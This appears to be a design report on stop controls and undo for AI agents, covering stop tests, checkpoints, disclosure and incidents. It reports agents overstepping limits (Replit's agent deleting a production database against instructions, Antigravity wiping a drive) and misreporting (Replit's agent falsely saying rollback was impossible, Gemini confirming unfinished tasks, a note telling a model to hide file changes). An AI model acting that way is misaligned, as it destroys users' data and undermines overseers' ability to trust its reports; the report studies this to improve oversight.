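5. **Keep watching.** If the slowest tool takes 30 seconds, watch the log for 60 seconds after "Stopped", and check for programs that are still running.
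6. **Test the other rules.** Leave an approval request open for a minute, reject it and check that nothing it covers took effect. Press stop while a request is open, then click Allow. Kill the agent just after an action commits, restart it and check that the action appears once. Give a three-second tool a one-second time limit.
7. **Test the test.** Without a stop, every action should appear in the log, or a product could pass by doing nothing. With the stop deliberately disabled, the test should fail.

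To pass, the product needs to meet three conditions at every moment tested. No action takes effect after "Stopped" appears. No action starts more than half a second after the press, which allows time for the signal to travel. "Stopped" appears within five seconds of the press if the tools are responding normally. When a fake service never replies, the product should report any action waiting on it as unresolved.

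These invented results show how a product could fail in different ways:

| Moment of the stop | Runs with an action after "Stopped" | Runs with an action started too late | Longest wait for "Stopped" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is writing | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0.3 seconds | Pass |
| An approval request is open | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0.4 seconds | Pass |
| The third of ten emails is being sent | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 2.2 seconds | Pass |
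| A 30-second command is running | 300 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0.3 seconds | Fail |
| A failed tool is waiting to try again | 4 of 300 | 4 of 300 | 0.4 seconds | Fail |
| A helper agent is working | 0 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 21 seconds | Fail |

The command fails the test every time because the stop never reaches it, as in Joshi's program. The four failures during the wait before a retry suggest a race, in which the result depends on whether the stop or the next attempt comes first. The app displays "Stopped" only after the helper agent finishes, so the message is accurate but the stop doesn't interrupt the agent's work. Averaging the six rows would hide these differences.

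The test uses 300 runs because a race may cause a fault in only a few of them. If a fault never appears in n runs, its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. That limit is 1% for 300 runs but 10% for 30, the number of repeats Joshi used for the two moments most likely to involve races. A fault that affects 1% of stops has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs, but only a 26% chance in 30. At a minute each, the full set of 1,800 runs takes about 30 hours, or an hour and a half with 20 running at a time, and there are no model fees.

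A stop control that fails once should count as having failed the test, even if the next run passes. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause. Some runs should also happen while the system is busy. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, the slowest 1% of control commands to the busiest site took about 2.3 seconds or more to get through, long enough for an agent to send several emails.

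Fake tools can't show how a real mail service or bank responds to a cancellation, so the team should repeat a few dozen runs with test accounts at those services. It should also run the real model on jobs that require two independent actions. The team can use the same logs as the answer key for a questionnaire about what users believe the button does. Khan's results apply only to the versions tested. An update can fix a fault or introduce one, so the team should rerun the scripted tests before every release and whenever the framework changes.

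## Reversing what the agent did before it was stopped

A stop control only has to interrupt a run. The agent's earlier work can be undone only if a means of recovery existed before the agent acted, such as an old copy of a file, a trash folder that keeps deleted emails, or a database backup.

Asking the agent to repair its own mistake is risky. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and moved each file to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked for them back, the agent was still acting as if the folder existed and could not recover them.

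Vanlightly therefore suggests that recovery may have to rely on systems outside the agent, such as a log that records each operation before it happens, storage that keeps old versions of data, and read-only backups.

### Four classes of effect

Yang and colleagues, who built the TaskVM control panel, sort an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. Splitting the reversible ones by who holds the old version helps the user know where to look for it.

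| Class | Examples | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable from a checkpoint | An edited source file | The checkpoint missed the file, or restoring it wipes newer work |
| Reversible by the service | An email in the trash, or a message that the mail service holds for a short time before sending | The time limit runs out |
| Open only to a compensating action | A wrong price sent to a customer, or a payment that the seller agrees to refund | The customer has already acted on the price, or the seller refuses |
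| Permanent | A file deleted with no copy anywhere, or a confidential message that someone has read | Nothing brings back the earlier state |

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the setup as much as on the action itself. Deleting a photo is reversible if the photo goes to a trash folder, but permanent if it doesn't and there is no other copy. If an email is sent after a delay, the user can cancel it until the delay ends, so a product team can make some actions reversible by adding a short wait.

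Payments are harder to classify. Yang and colleagues count a completed financial settlement as irreversible, although a refund may offset it. Someone else usually decides whether to give a refund, so an agent product shouldn't promise one.

### What coding agents save

Many coding agents make checkpoints automatically, but the checkpoints differ in ways that matter after a stop. The table compares the documentation of Copilot CLI (GitHub's command-line agent), Claude Code (from Anthropic), and Cursor. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026 but kept its *agent harness*, the software around the model.

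| | Copilot CLI | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it saves | Before each prompt | Before each prompt | Before the agent makes significant changes |
| Files changed with the agent's editing tools | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Files changed by shell commands (typed system commands) | Restored | Not restored | Not specified |
| The user's own later edits | Wiped | Usually kept, unless they are in a file the agent also edited | Not tracked, according to an older version of the documentation |
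| Conversation | Always goes back with the files | The user can restore files, conversation or both | Stays as it is |
| Other gaps | Files over 10 MB, and any step that changes more than 500 files | Most edits by helper agents, and files that are links to other files | Agents running in the cloud or in the background |

The first two products make opposite compromises. Claude Code tracks the files that its own editing tools change, but not changes made by shell commands. A shell command can change any file on the computer, so there is often no way to tell beforehand which ones to copy. Copilot CLI returns the whole project folder to its earlier state, which also undoes changes that shell commands made there. But it erases whatever the user has typed into any file since the snapshot, and it deletes new files even if the user made them.

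Neither compromise is clearly better. A complete restore loses little if the user doesn't edit the project while the agent works, but it could erase an afternoon's work if they do.

None of these checkpoints can undo changes to an outside service or a database on another computer. Copilot CLI might restore a small database kept as a file in the project folder, but most live products don't store their data that way.

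Because Copilot CLI and Claude Code save once per prompt, a long run may have only one restore point, at its start. If the agent works well for fifty minutes and badly for ten, going back discards the whole hour. Users can avoid this by giving the agent smaller tasks or saving good versions in Git along the way.

Some products also delete checkpoints. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. In Copilot CLI, rewinding permanently deletes the chosen snapshot and every later one, so a user who goes back too far can't return to a later one. Replit, a service for building apps with an agent, lets users roll forward again after rolling back, according to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

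Some products don't offer checkpoints in the modes where the risk is greatest. Tabnine's coding agent normally makes a checkpoint before it changes a file, but not in the mode where it acts without asking for approval. In a Cursor forum thread, *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, a user who couldn't find the restore button learned that cloud and background agents don't have one, because their changes happen on a remote machine.

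When Claude Code has no tracked file changes to reverse, its menu offers to restore the conversation but not the code. A user who sees only that option but knows the agent changed files can conclude that it changed them in a way Claude Code doesn't track, and should look for another copy of the files before doing anything else.

### A deleted drive

In November 2025, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece was using Google's Antigravity to build a program for sorting photos. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies him only as Tassos M. He had turned on Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without waiting for the user.

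The agent tried to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files. According to AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026), it ran "rmdir /s /q d:\", which deletes everything on the D: drive. The "/s" includes every subfolder, and the "/q" turns off the confirmation prompt. The files didn't go to the Recycle Bin because it is a feature of Windows' file manager that typed deletion commands don't use. Someone who has always deleted files with the mouse could easily assume that an agent's deletions go there too.

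Tassos could not recover the files, but most of them were already on another drive. That backup helped him more than any of the checkpoints described above would have. Claude Code's checkpoints could not have undone a deletion made by a shell command. Copilot CLI's cover only the project folder and skip files over 10 MB, which include many photographers' originals. Cursor stores its checkpoints on the user's computer, so a command that wipes the drive they are on destroys them too.

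Pressing stop during the deletion might have saved any files the command had not yet reached. Stopping also helps recovery software, which works best if nothing writes new data to the drive.

This is one user's account, supported by a video of the agent's console. Google told The Register that it was investigating. A later post on Google's forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, describes a very similar command wiping personal folders from a C: drive, again bypassing the Recycle Bin.

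Users on Reddit blamed Tassos for choosing Turbo mode, and he accepted part of the blame. The choice mattered because, with approvals switched on, the same model would have had to show him the command before running it, though someone who knows only a little programming might have approved it anyway. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 public incidents, found that what people can stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model.

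### Replit's wrong answer about rollback

The best-known case of an agent wrongly describing its own undo function happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted the app's database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without permission.

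The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and posted on July 19 that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work" (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). His own post is a better source than Fortune (2025), which reports that he recovered the data "manually". That may just mean that he started the rollback himself.

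SaaStr describes the false answer as deception, but also gives a simpler explanation, which is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. A model asked about a feature it has no information on can give a confident wrong answer without any intent to deceive. SaaStr writes that the answer nearly prevented the recovery.

The Stack was less sympathetic, pointing out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin could have checked the guide, but it's understandable that he first asked the agent, which was already answering questions on his screen. Users should treat an agent's statement that something can't be undone, or that it has restored everything, as a guess, and check the product's history panel or ask its support staff before relying on it.

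According to SaaStr, Replit has since separated its development database from the one that holds live data, and given the agent access to the documentation it had lacked. Replit also appears to have changed what rollback does. The 2025 guide describes a rollback that includes database changes. According to the current documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it, and even then restores only the development database. Restoring live data is a separate procedure.

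The new default is sensible because rolling back a live database also erases whatever customers have done since the checkpoint. But someone who learned from Lemkin's story that one click restores everything would now be wrong about the same product.

### Research on undoing an agent's work

Designers have had advice on this for some time. Microsoft's *Pattern 9C* covers AI that automatically changes a user's input and may be wrong, as a spelling corrector can. The software should tell users that it changed something and let them reverse it. Microsoft lists common failures: users may not realise they can correct the system, may not know how, or may not be able to tell which change a correction applies to.

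All three are likely after a run in which an agent edited files, changed a database and wrote to people. The pattern also depends on reversal being possible, so an agent product needs to identify the effects it can't reverse.

When a user requests a rollback, TaskVM works from its log of completed actions, so recovery doesn't depend on the agent's memory. It first shows a preview that marks the effects it can't automatically offset. It then reverses what it can through the applications' own screens, for example by clearing a form. For something like a mistaken notification, it can send a cancellation message.

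Yang and colleagues tested this in an automated benchmark against two ordinary screen-operating agents that used the same model. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that called for it. The other agents had no restore function and never restored the earlier state, in 3 trials for one and 5 for the other. Such a function can work, but two failures in six trials would be a poor record for an undo button. In a separate set of 18 harder tests, the only failure was also a rollback.

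In the study of 37 people, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with a chat window, on a scale starting at 1. They rated their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, 17 times in total, while two people used it with chat, four times in total. Thirteen of the 17 rollbacks with TaskVM came in tasks that hadn't called for one, so people evidently wanted the feature once they could see it.

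But the agent's work was prerecorded, so the study did not test whether rollback could repair a real mistake. Participants' trust rose without evidence that the undo worked, which is worrying if a product's rollback button restores only part of what its label suggests. Fourteen participants later returned to try TaskVM with a live model, and two asked for automatic checkpoints where failure is most likely. That is a good idea for coding agents too, because the state before a shell command or a database change is often more useful to return to than the state at the last prompt.

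### Whether stop should revert automatically

A product that can restore files could do so whenever the user presses stop. The case for this is that people often stop an agent because it is doing the wrong thing. An agent stopped after renaming a function in seven of twelve files may leave a program that doesn't run, and a user who isn't a developer may not know how to repair it. Reverting also does what users expect if they believe stop means cancel.

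The case for keeping the changes is that people also stop an agent for other reasons, such as to check something or add an instruction. The Cursor user whose stop rolled back every change since the last prompt had only wanted to pause. An automatic revert that worked like Copilot CLI's would also erase the user's own edits, and the user might not notice for days.

A rough calculation helps to compare the two defaults. Let p be the share of stops after which the user wants the changes gone. Let c be the cost of keeping changes that the user wanted gone, and L the cost of reverting changes that the user wanted to keep. Reverting automatically is the better default when

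p > L ÷ (L + c)

Suppose an unwanted revert destroys 20 minutes of work (L = 1,200 seconds), and a user who wants to revert can do it with a button in 10 seconds (c = 10 seconds). Automatic revert is then better only if more than 99% of people who press stop want it. If the product can restore reverted work in 10 seconds, L drops to 10 seconds and the threshold falls to 50%.

These figures assume that the user knows the changes are still there. If a typical user who wanted them gone wrongly believes that stop removed them, and the mistake takes an hour to fix later, c is 3,600 seconds and the threshold falls to 25%. Keeping changes is therefore a good default only if the product makes it obvious that they remain.

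For most coding agents, the best choice is probably to stop, keep the files as they are, list what changed and offer a revert button next to the list. The product should save the current state before reverting, so that the user can undo the revert. It should also wait for every command to end before reverting, since a script that is still running can overwrite the restored files.

Many databases are an exception because they can group several changes into a *transaction*, which either takes effect completely or not at all. Interrupting a transaction normally undoes the changes made so far. This is the right behaviour because a partly completed operation, such as a half-finished bank transfer, is useless.

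Pressing stop should never automatically trigger a compensating action, such as a correction email. The correction is a new message to a real person, and an agent that has just sent the wrong price may get the correction wrong too. The product can draft the email and let the user decide whether to send it.

### Twelve files, a migration and three messages

Suppose a small online shop stores each customer's full name in one column of its database. The owner asks a coding agent to split the column into first names and surnames and tell the people affected. The agent does three things:

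- It edits 12 files, ten with its editing tool and two with a shell command that replaces text.
- It runs a *database migration*, a script that changes how a database is organised. This one creates two new columns, fills them and deletes the old one.
- It sends three messages: a chat message to a colleague, an email to the company that prints the shipping labels, and an email to the accountant that the mail service holds for ten minutes before sending.

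Meanwhile, the owner fixes a typo in a thirteenth file, then notices that "de la Cruz" has become "Cruz" and presses stop. All the files are small, and the database is on a separate server.

| Change | Claude Code, restoring code | Copilot CLI, rewinding | Left to do by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten files edited with the editing tool | Restored | Restored | Nothing |
| Two files edited by the shell command | Not restored | Restored | With Claude Code, bring them back from Git |
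| The owner's typo fix | Kept | Wiped | With Copilot CLI, make the fix again |
| The database migration | Not restored | Not restored | Recover the old names from a backup |
| Chat message to the colleague | Still there | Still there | Delete it, and explain if the colleague has read it |
| Email to the label company | Still there | Still there | Send a correction |
| Email to the accountant | Still waiting to go out | Still waiting to go out | Cancel it within the ten minutes |

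The agent made 16 changes, counting each file and message separately. Claude Code reverses 10 of them. Copilot CLI reverses 12, but it also reverses a change the owner made and wanted to keep. Cursor would reverse at least the same 10 as Claude Code.

Rolling back only the files would probably make things worse. The old code looks for a column that no longer exists, so the shop would go from displaying some names wrongly to not working at all. Neon, a database company, warns that reverting an app's code without its database can lead to broken queries and mismatched data.

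The order of the repair therefore matters:

1. Cancel the accountant's email, since that option disappears in ten minutes.
2. Check that the agent's commands have ended, take the shop offline, and copy the project folder and the database as they are now. If the repair goes wrong, the owner can at least return to this point.
3. Load last night's backup into a separate database and copy only the old names from it. Restoring the whole backup would erase every order since then. Joining the new columns back together won't work either, because "de la" is in neither of them. Customers who signed up after the backup need checking by hand, perhaps against their order confirmations.
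4. Put the old column back, roll back the files, restore any that the rollback missed, redo the typo fix and test the shop before reopening it.
5. Delete the chat message and write to the label company. If it has already printed labels with the wrong surnames, it can print new ones, but parcels that have left the warehouse are beyond recall.
6. Edit the original prompt before trying again. After a rewind, Copilot CLI removes the later part of the conversation and puts the old prompt back in the input box. If the owner simply presses Enter, the agent starts the same job with no record of having contacted anyone, and may send all three messages again.

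## Telling users what a stop control does

To plan a repair, the shop owner in the last example had to know that the agent had changed twelve files and a database and sent three messages. Anyone who stops an agent similarly needs to know which actions finished, whether any were under way, what is still running, and what they can undo. A product can tell them on the button itself, in a message after they press it, on a help page, or in documentation for developers. Much of the useful detail is now in help pages and developer documentation, where someone watching an agent misbehave is least likely to look.

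### What companies tell users

When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI told users that "you're always in control" and that they could stop tasks at any point. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product and directs users to ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

ChatGPT Work can operate a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information, but doesn't explain what happens to a form that ChatGPT has submitted or is submitting. It does explain that the task continues after the user closes the computer, and pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. A task can also continue after a voice call ends, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*.

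Confirmation prompts reduce the need for a stop control. OpenAI designed ChatGPT to ask before it makes a payment or confirms a booking, so the user can refuse. This helps only if the software identifies which actions are hard to reverse.

Anthropic's advice about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, has the same gap. *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users three times to stop a task that looks wrong, but never tells them what will remain afterwards. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, which covers Claude clicking and typing in the user's own apps, adds only that "You can stop Claude at any point". *Get started with Claude Cowork* says that deleting a task removes it from the user's history immediately, but doesn't specify whether this also ends work in progress. A user who deletes a misbehaving task may lose the best record of what it did.

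The two coding agents in this table come with more specific information.

| | ChatGPT Work | Claude Cowork | Claude Code | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do finished actions remain after a stop? | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, Claude "keeps the work done so far" | Implied, since Copilot abandons only the changes it hasn't made yet |
| Can an action under way still finish? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, for file writes |
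| Does other work continue? | Tasks continue after the user leaves; the effect of a stop on scheduled tasks is not stated | Tasks continue after the user leaves; the effect of a stop on scheduled tasks is not stated | Helper agents in the background have their own stop keys | Background agents may need a further key press |
| How can the user undo changes? | Not stated | Not stated, though Anthropic advises keeping backups | Rewind, with a list of exceptions | Rewind, with contradictory accounts of what it restores |

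The Claude Code quotation comes from a table of keyboard shortcuts in Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. Developers, who can usually inspect files and logs, therefore get better information than people using an agent for email and shopping. This is backwards, especially as companies hold the second group responsible for the results. Anthropic tells Cowork users that they remain responsible for messages sent, purchases made and anything a scheduled task does. Google also makes users responsible for Gemini's actions in Chrome, according to *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

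Google is unusually frank in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, warning that if a schedule runs while users are offline, they "may not be able to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action". It advises against scheduling sensitive tasks.

Scheduled work is easy to overlook because its controls are often on a different screen. ChatGPT users manage it on a page called Scheduled, and deleting a task's chat pauses the task, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't specify whether pausing a task ends a run that has already started. Some tasks start whenever an email or Slack message arrives, up to 30 times an hour, so a user who stops one run probably also has to pause the task to prevent the next. Users may also have tasks they didn't create, since connecting a bank account can automatically set up a weekly finance update.

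Smaller products show that good disclosure can be short. Strobes' *Workflow controls* explains that when a user presses Pause, the agent "finishes the current sub-action, then stops and waits". Replit tells users that Cancel stops the task, discards work in progress, leaves the main version of the app unchanged and can't be reversed. That is close to the old meaning of Cancel. Replit can promise this because it doesn't apply the agent's changes to the main version until later. The promise wouldn't cover an email the agent had already sent.

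At the other extreme, a screenshot in Hercules' *Stop the Agent* shows a list of the agent's tool calls followed by "You stopped the response". A response is text, but the user also needs to know what happened to the tool calls.

### Copilot CLI's two stop keys

GitHub's help page for Copilot CLI is detailed but can still leave a user unsure which key to press. Both Esc and Ctrl+C can stop Copilot. GitHub recommends Esc for selective intervention and calls Ctrl+C "a hard stop". It also explains that Copilot will finish a file write already in progress, so the file isn't left corrupted, but will abandon any changes it has only planned.

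That explains an in-flight action well, but it covers only files. If Copilot is running a command that has already sent a request to a server, the user can't tell from this explanation whether the request will go through.

The effect of each key also depends on what Copilot is doing and on whether the user has queued further prompts.

| Situation | Pressing Esc | Pressing Ctrl+C |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot is working and no prompts are waiting | Shows "Esc again to cancel"; a second press within half a second cancels | Cancels immediately |
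| Copilot is working and prompts are waiting | Shows the same reminder; a second press removes the newest waiting prompt | Removes the newest waiting prompt, and the work continues |
| Copilot is asking for permission | Refuses that one request, and Copilot continues without the tool | Not stated |

If a user has queued three follow-up prompts when Copilot starts deleting the wrong files, the first three presses of Ctrl+C remove the prompts, and only the fourth stops the deletion. A second press within two seconds can also close the session if the input area is empty, and GitHub doesn't explain which rule applies when prompts are waiting. A user who presses Esc during a permission request may think they have stopped Copilot when they have only refused one action.

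In an earlier version of the page, GitHub said that one press of Ctrl+C cancelled the operation and cleared all waiting prompts, and that one press of Esc cancelled the operation if no prompts were waiting. Users who learned those rules now expect the wrong behavior because the controls have changed. GitHub may have wanted to prevent accidental cancellations, which is reasonable for Esc. It makes less sense for a hard stop to cancel waiting prompts before running work.

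Pressing Esc twice quickly cancels a running shell command. If there is none, it stops the response, and if there is no response to stop, it stops background agents. A user with all three running may therefore have to repeat the double press. If nothing is running and the input area is empty, it opens the rewind menu.

GitHub's description of rewinding has changed too, and the current version contradicts itself. According to the main text, a rewind reverts only the files Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. Users can also rewind only the conversation and leave all files alone. If this is right, the shop owner's typo fix would now survive. But a warning on the same page still describes the old rewind, which erases the user's own edits. Until GitHub corrects the page, it is safer for users to save a copy of their work before rewinding.

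### One key in four products

Developers often use several coding agents, and Ctrl+C doesn't mean quite the same thing in any two of these:

| Product | Ctrl+C during a run | How to end background work |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI | Removes a waiting prompt if there is one, and otherwise cancels the operation | Press Esc twice, possibly more than once |
| Claude Code | Cancels the current input or generation | Press Ctrl+X and then Ctrl+K, twice within three seconds, to kill helper agents |
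| Codex CLI | Interrupts the run but leaves background commands running | Type "/stop" |
| Grok Build | Clears any text in the active prompt box first, and otherwise cancels the run | Select the task and press X |

The Grok Build entry comes from xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts*. If a user has started typing a message, such as "stop deleting my files", the first press of the shortcut clears the text and a second press stops the agent. xAI lists Cursor as a separate program, so these shortcuts seem to belong to xAI's own terminal agent, not to the editor that recently took its name.

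OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* says that "/stop" ends background commands in Codex. In OpenClaw, the same command aborts the agent's run. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* also tells users to press Ctrl+C to close Codex when they have finished.

Codex used to end background commands whenever the user interrupted a run. This was changed because it was "surprising" for developers who had left a test server running, according to a code change preserved in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex project. That is a good reason, but the new behavior will surprise anyone who expects one press to stop everything. Neither choice suits every user, so the product has to display what it left running. Codex's "/ps" command lists each background command with its latest output, but users have to know to type it.

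### Yan's three design requirements

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Ting Yan uses the 30 incidents with coding agents to propose three requirements for agent interfaces. Yan offers them as "requirements to test, not as validated solutions", and nobody seems to have tested them as a set.

When a user gives an agent permission to do a task, the interface should show which part of the software enforces each limit, which actions the limit covers, how long it lasts, and what can switch it off. In one of Yan's cases, a "demo mode" for screen sharing turned off a user's safety checks for three days, while the product's diagnostic tool reported no problem. The interface should also show what a stop control covers. If the control stops the main agent but not the scheduled jobs, the user should be able to see that before relying on it.

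The most important requirement here is to make the result of stopping visible. Yan asks that agents confirm a stop with a lasting change in their actual state, separate completed actions from cancelled ones, and mark any retried change so that trying again can't duplicate it. In one Codex incident, part of the software reported an error although another part had already completed the change. The error prompted the user to retry, which created duplicate work. A product can cause the same problem after a stop if it labels an action "failed" when it has only lost contact with the process running it.

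For repeating tasks, Yan wants users to see a running count and the condition that will end the task. With that display, the user who counted 116 runs of a schedule limited to 17 would have seen the problem at run 18.

Yan's last requirement is to tell users which state a recovery restores. Several Codex users resumed an interrupted task and saw the history jump back to an earlier point, although their later work was still saved on disk. This happened because the software couldn't read a usage figure stored as a decimal, 82.0. OpenAI's fix prevents new cases but doesn't repair histories that are already stuck, so some users edited the saved files by hand. Yan proposes showing users what resuming will repeat before offering a Continue button, and keeping restoring the conversation separate from restoring files or outside systems.

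All three are sensible, but they come from one researcher's reading of reports by people whose controls had failed. Those reports can't show that a better display would have prevented the harm. The closest experiment, on TaskVM, was too small to show whether people understood the state of a run better.

### A message for after the stop

This example shows how a product could apply the second requirement to the agent emailing ten customers. The agent has sent four emails and changed a price list, a helper agent is looking up phone numbers, and a follow-up message is due tomorrow. The words in square brackets are buttons.

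> **No new emails will go out, but one may already be on its way.**
>
> **Done:** 4 emails about the price change. 1 edit to the price list.
>
> **Interrupted:** The email to R. Lind. The mail service hasn't confirmed whether it went out. The agent didn't send the other 5. [Edit and resume]
>
> **Still running:** The helper agent looking up phone numbers. It can no longer send or change anything. [End it]
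>
> **On hold:** Tomorrow's 9:00 follow-up. [Keep] [Delete]
>
> **You can undo:** The price list edit. [Undo]
>
> **You can't undo:** The 4 sent emails. [See who got them] [Draft a correction]

A message that says only "Stopped" suggests that emails six to ten won't go out, but explains nothing else. Someone who thinks stopping recalls sent messages has no reason to doubt it. The longer message answers all seven questions in the questionnaire proposed earlier, including whether the task can resume, and its line about the sent emails directly corrects the most harmful mistake.

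The heading avoids the word "Stopped" because the product can't yet account for the fifth email. Once the mail service replies and the helper agent ends, the heading can change to "Stopped" and the email can move to one of the other lines. The message should stay in the conversation because users who leave after pressing stop will need it when they return.

Most stop messages can be much shorter. If the agent has only read files, "Stopped. The agent hadn't changed anything." is enough, and it is more reassuring than a list of empty categories.

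The product could also show a short caption under the button before anyone presses it, such as "Stops new actions. Doesn't undo finished ones." That caption would be false in a product that reverts files when the user presses stop, so designers need to check what their own button does before copying it.

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues give a more general reason for such a message in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*. They list twelve problems in communication between people and agents, including how to tell the user about side effects and other changes to the environment. They note from earlier research that poor feedback often leaves people doing laborious checks to find out whether a computer has understood them. If the message says only "Stopped", a careful user has to make those checks in the mailbox, the price list and the schedule.

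### Whether the extra detail would help

People often don't read warnings, and Yan cites research showing that permission dialogs often fail to convey what they grant. Users are more likely to read a stop message, because they have just interrupted the agent themselves and probably want to know what it did, whereas a permission request interrupts them when they want to get on with something else. A frightened user may still read only the heading, so it should contain the most urgent fact. The buttons should offer the next steps, so that a user who skips the explanation can still act.

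The team could test this by randomly showing people either "Stopped" or the longer message, then asking whether the four emails are still in the customers' inboxes. If the longer message doesn't change their answers, the team should rewrite it or drop it.

**Detail slows down an urgent act** if users have to read it before the agent stops. The example message has roughly 90 words, which take more than 20 seconds to read at four words a second. An agent sending one email a second could finish the whole job in that time. The product should halt the agent on the first press and explain afterwards. Copilot requires a second press of Esc, which wrongly delays the stop, although only briefly.

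Too much detail can still slow the repair. Bansal and colleagues treat choosing the right level of detail as a separate problem, and note that different users need different amounts. After a run that changed 300 files, the message should give the number of files and link to the list. It should state any payment separately, because a payment may need attention within minutes.

**The outcome of an action may be unknown.** A bank may not reply, or the connection may have dropped just after the agent submitted a payment. This is the strongest of the three objections, and it rules out a message that sorts every action into "done" or "not done", but it doesn't justify giving the user less information. "The hotel hasn't confirmed the payment. Check with them before booking again" gives the user a clear next step, whereas "Stopped" could lead them to pay twice.

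When Claude Code can't restore some files, it already displays "Restored the code, but skipped N files". But the names of the skipped files are in a debug log, which users have to turn on before restoring, so those who didn't expect a problem can't see which files were skipped. Displaying the names would be a small change that would help users a lot.

Some products can't show even a partial list because they don't log when each tool acts. Their developers should add that log, which they also need for testing the stop control. Until then, the product can display "Stopping requested. Finished actions remain, and some may still complete."

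### The agent's own account

Many users will ask the agent what it did before they stopped it. Its answer can help, because the agent may have the names of the files it edited and the reasons for each change. But the model answers from its *context*, the text the software has supplied to it, and an interruption can leave that text incomplete.

If the user presses stop while the fifth email is going out, the software may discard the mail tool's reply. The model then has a record of its request to send the email but not of the result. It might reasonably report that it sent four emails or five, and only checking the mailbox would show which is right. It may also have no record of what a helper agent did, or of early steps that the software removed when it compacted the conversation.

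Claude Code's "/btw" command, which lets users ask a quick side question while Claude is working, shows this limit. Anthropic says Claude answers only from what is already in the conversation and can't read files or run commands to check. So Claude may sound confident when it answers "/btw did you delete anything?", but it hasn't checked the files.

The context can also contain false information. In one of Yan's incidents, Claude Code's own software added a note to a tool's output. The note falsely attributed changes in some files to the user or to a *linter*, a program that tidies code, and included instructions not to mention the changes to the user. A helper agent treated the note as a possible attack and checked the files again. A model that accepted the note could have passed on a false account without making any mistake of its own.

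Models also misreport their work when nobody has interrupted them. In *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Google warns users of its phone agent that Gemini may confirm that a task is done when it isn't. Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Mittal and colleagues also found misreporting among the failures they collected from Reddit, but complaints can't show how often agents misreport in general, let alone after a stop.

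A product team could measure this with the fake tools it uses to test the stop control. After each stop, the tester would ask the agent to list what it had done and what was unfinished, then compare the answer with the log. The score should separate actions the agent left out, actions it invented, and uncertain actions it reported as definite. Leaving out a sent email is usually worse than listing one that was never sent, because the user won't know there is anything to check.

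The software should write the stop message from the log, not have the model write it. It can then give the model the same logged results before the model answers any questions, so that the message and the answers start from the same facts. If the agent adds its own summary, the product should label it as the agent's and keep it separate from the recorded results.

Users of current products can check records that the model didn't write. In Codex, "/diff" shows the changes to the project's files according to Git, including new files that Git isn't tracking yet. In Claude Code, Ctrl+O opens a detailed record of the tools Claude used. That record is worth opening after any stop, because the normal view can reduce three actions in a workplace chat to the line "Called slack 3 times". For emails, the sent folder is a better record than the agent's own account or its transcript.

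## Judging whether a stop control gives human oversight

A stop control gives people oversight of an agent only if they can use it to prevent harm that matters. They have to notice the problem, reach the control and get the stop signal to the agent's tools in time, and be able to repair whatever the agent did before it stopped. Even if the control passes every test, the agent can still act too fast for anyone to oversee.

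### How much happens before the halt

The number of actions that take effect before a halt is roughly

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + f

where r is the number of actions per second, t₁ is the time the user takes to notice the problem, t₂ is the time they take to press stop, t₃ is the time the signal takes to reach the tool, and f is the number of in-flight actions that still go through.

Suppose an agent deletes two files a second. The user notices after 30 seconds, and the deletions halt 5 seconds later. By then the agent has deleted 2 × 35 = 70 files, plus any it was still in the middle of deleting. If the tool deletes files in batches of 20 and can't interrupt a batch, finishing the current batch could delete nearly 20 more.

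Most of the files are lost before the user notices the deletions. Making both the button and the signal instant would save only 10 files, while noticing after 15 seconds would save 30. A user who checks on the agent every ten minutes will notice after five minutes on average, when the agent has already deleted about 600 files. An alert at the first deletion would therefore help more than a faster button.

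Slowing the agent down helps too. With the same 35-second response, limiting the agent to one deletion every 3.5 seconds would keep the loss to 10 files. Few people would mind the delay, because deleting files is rarely urgent.

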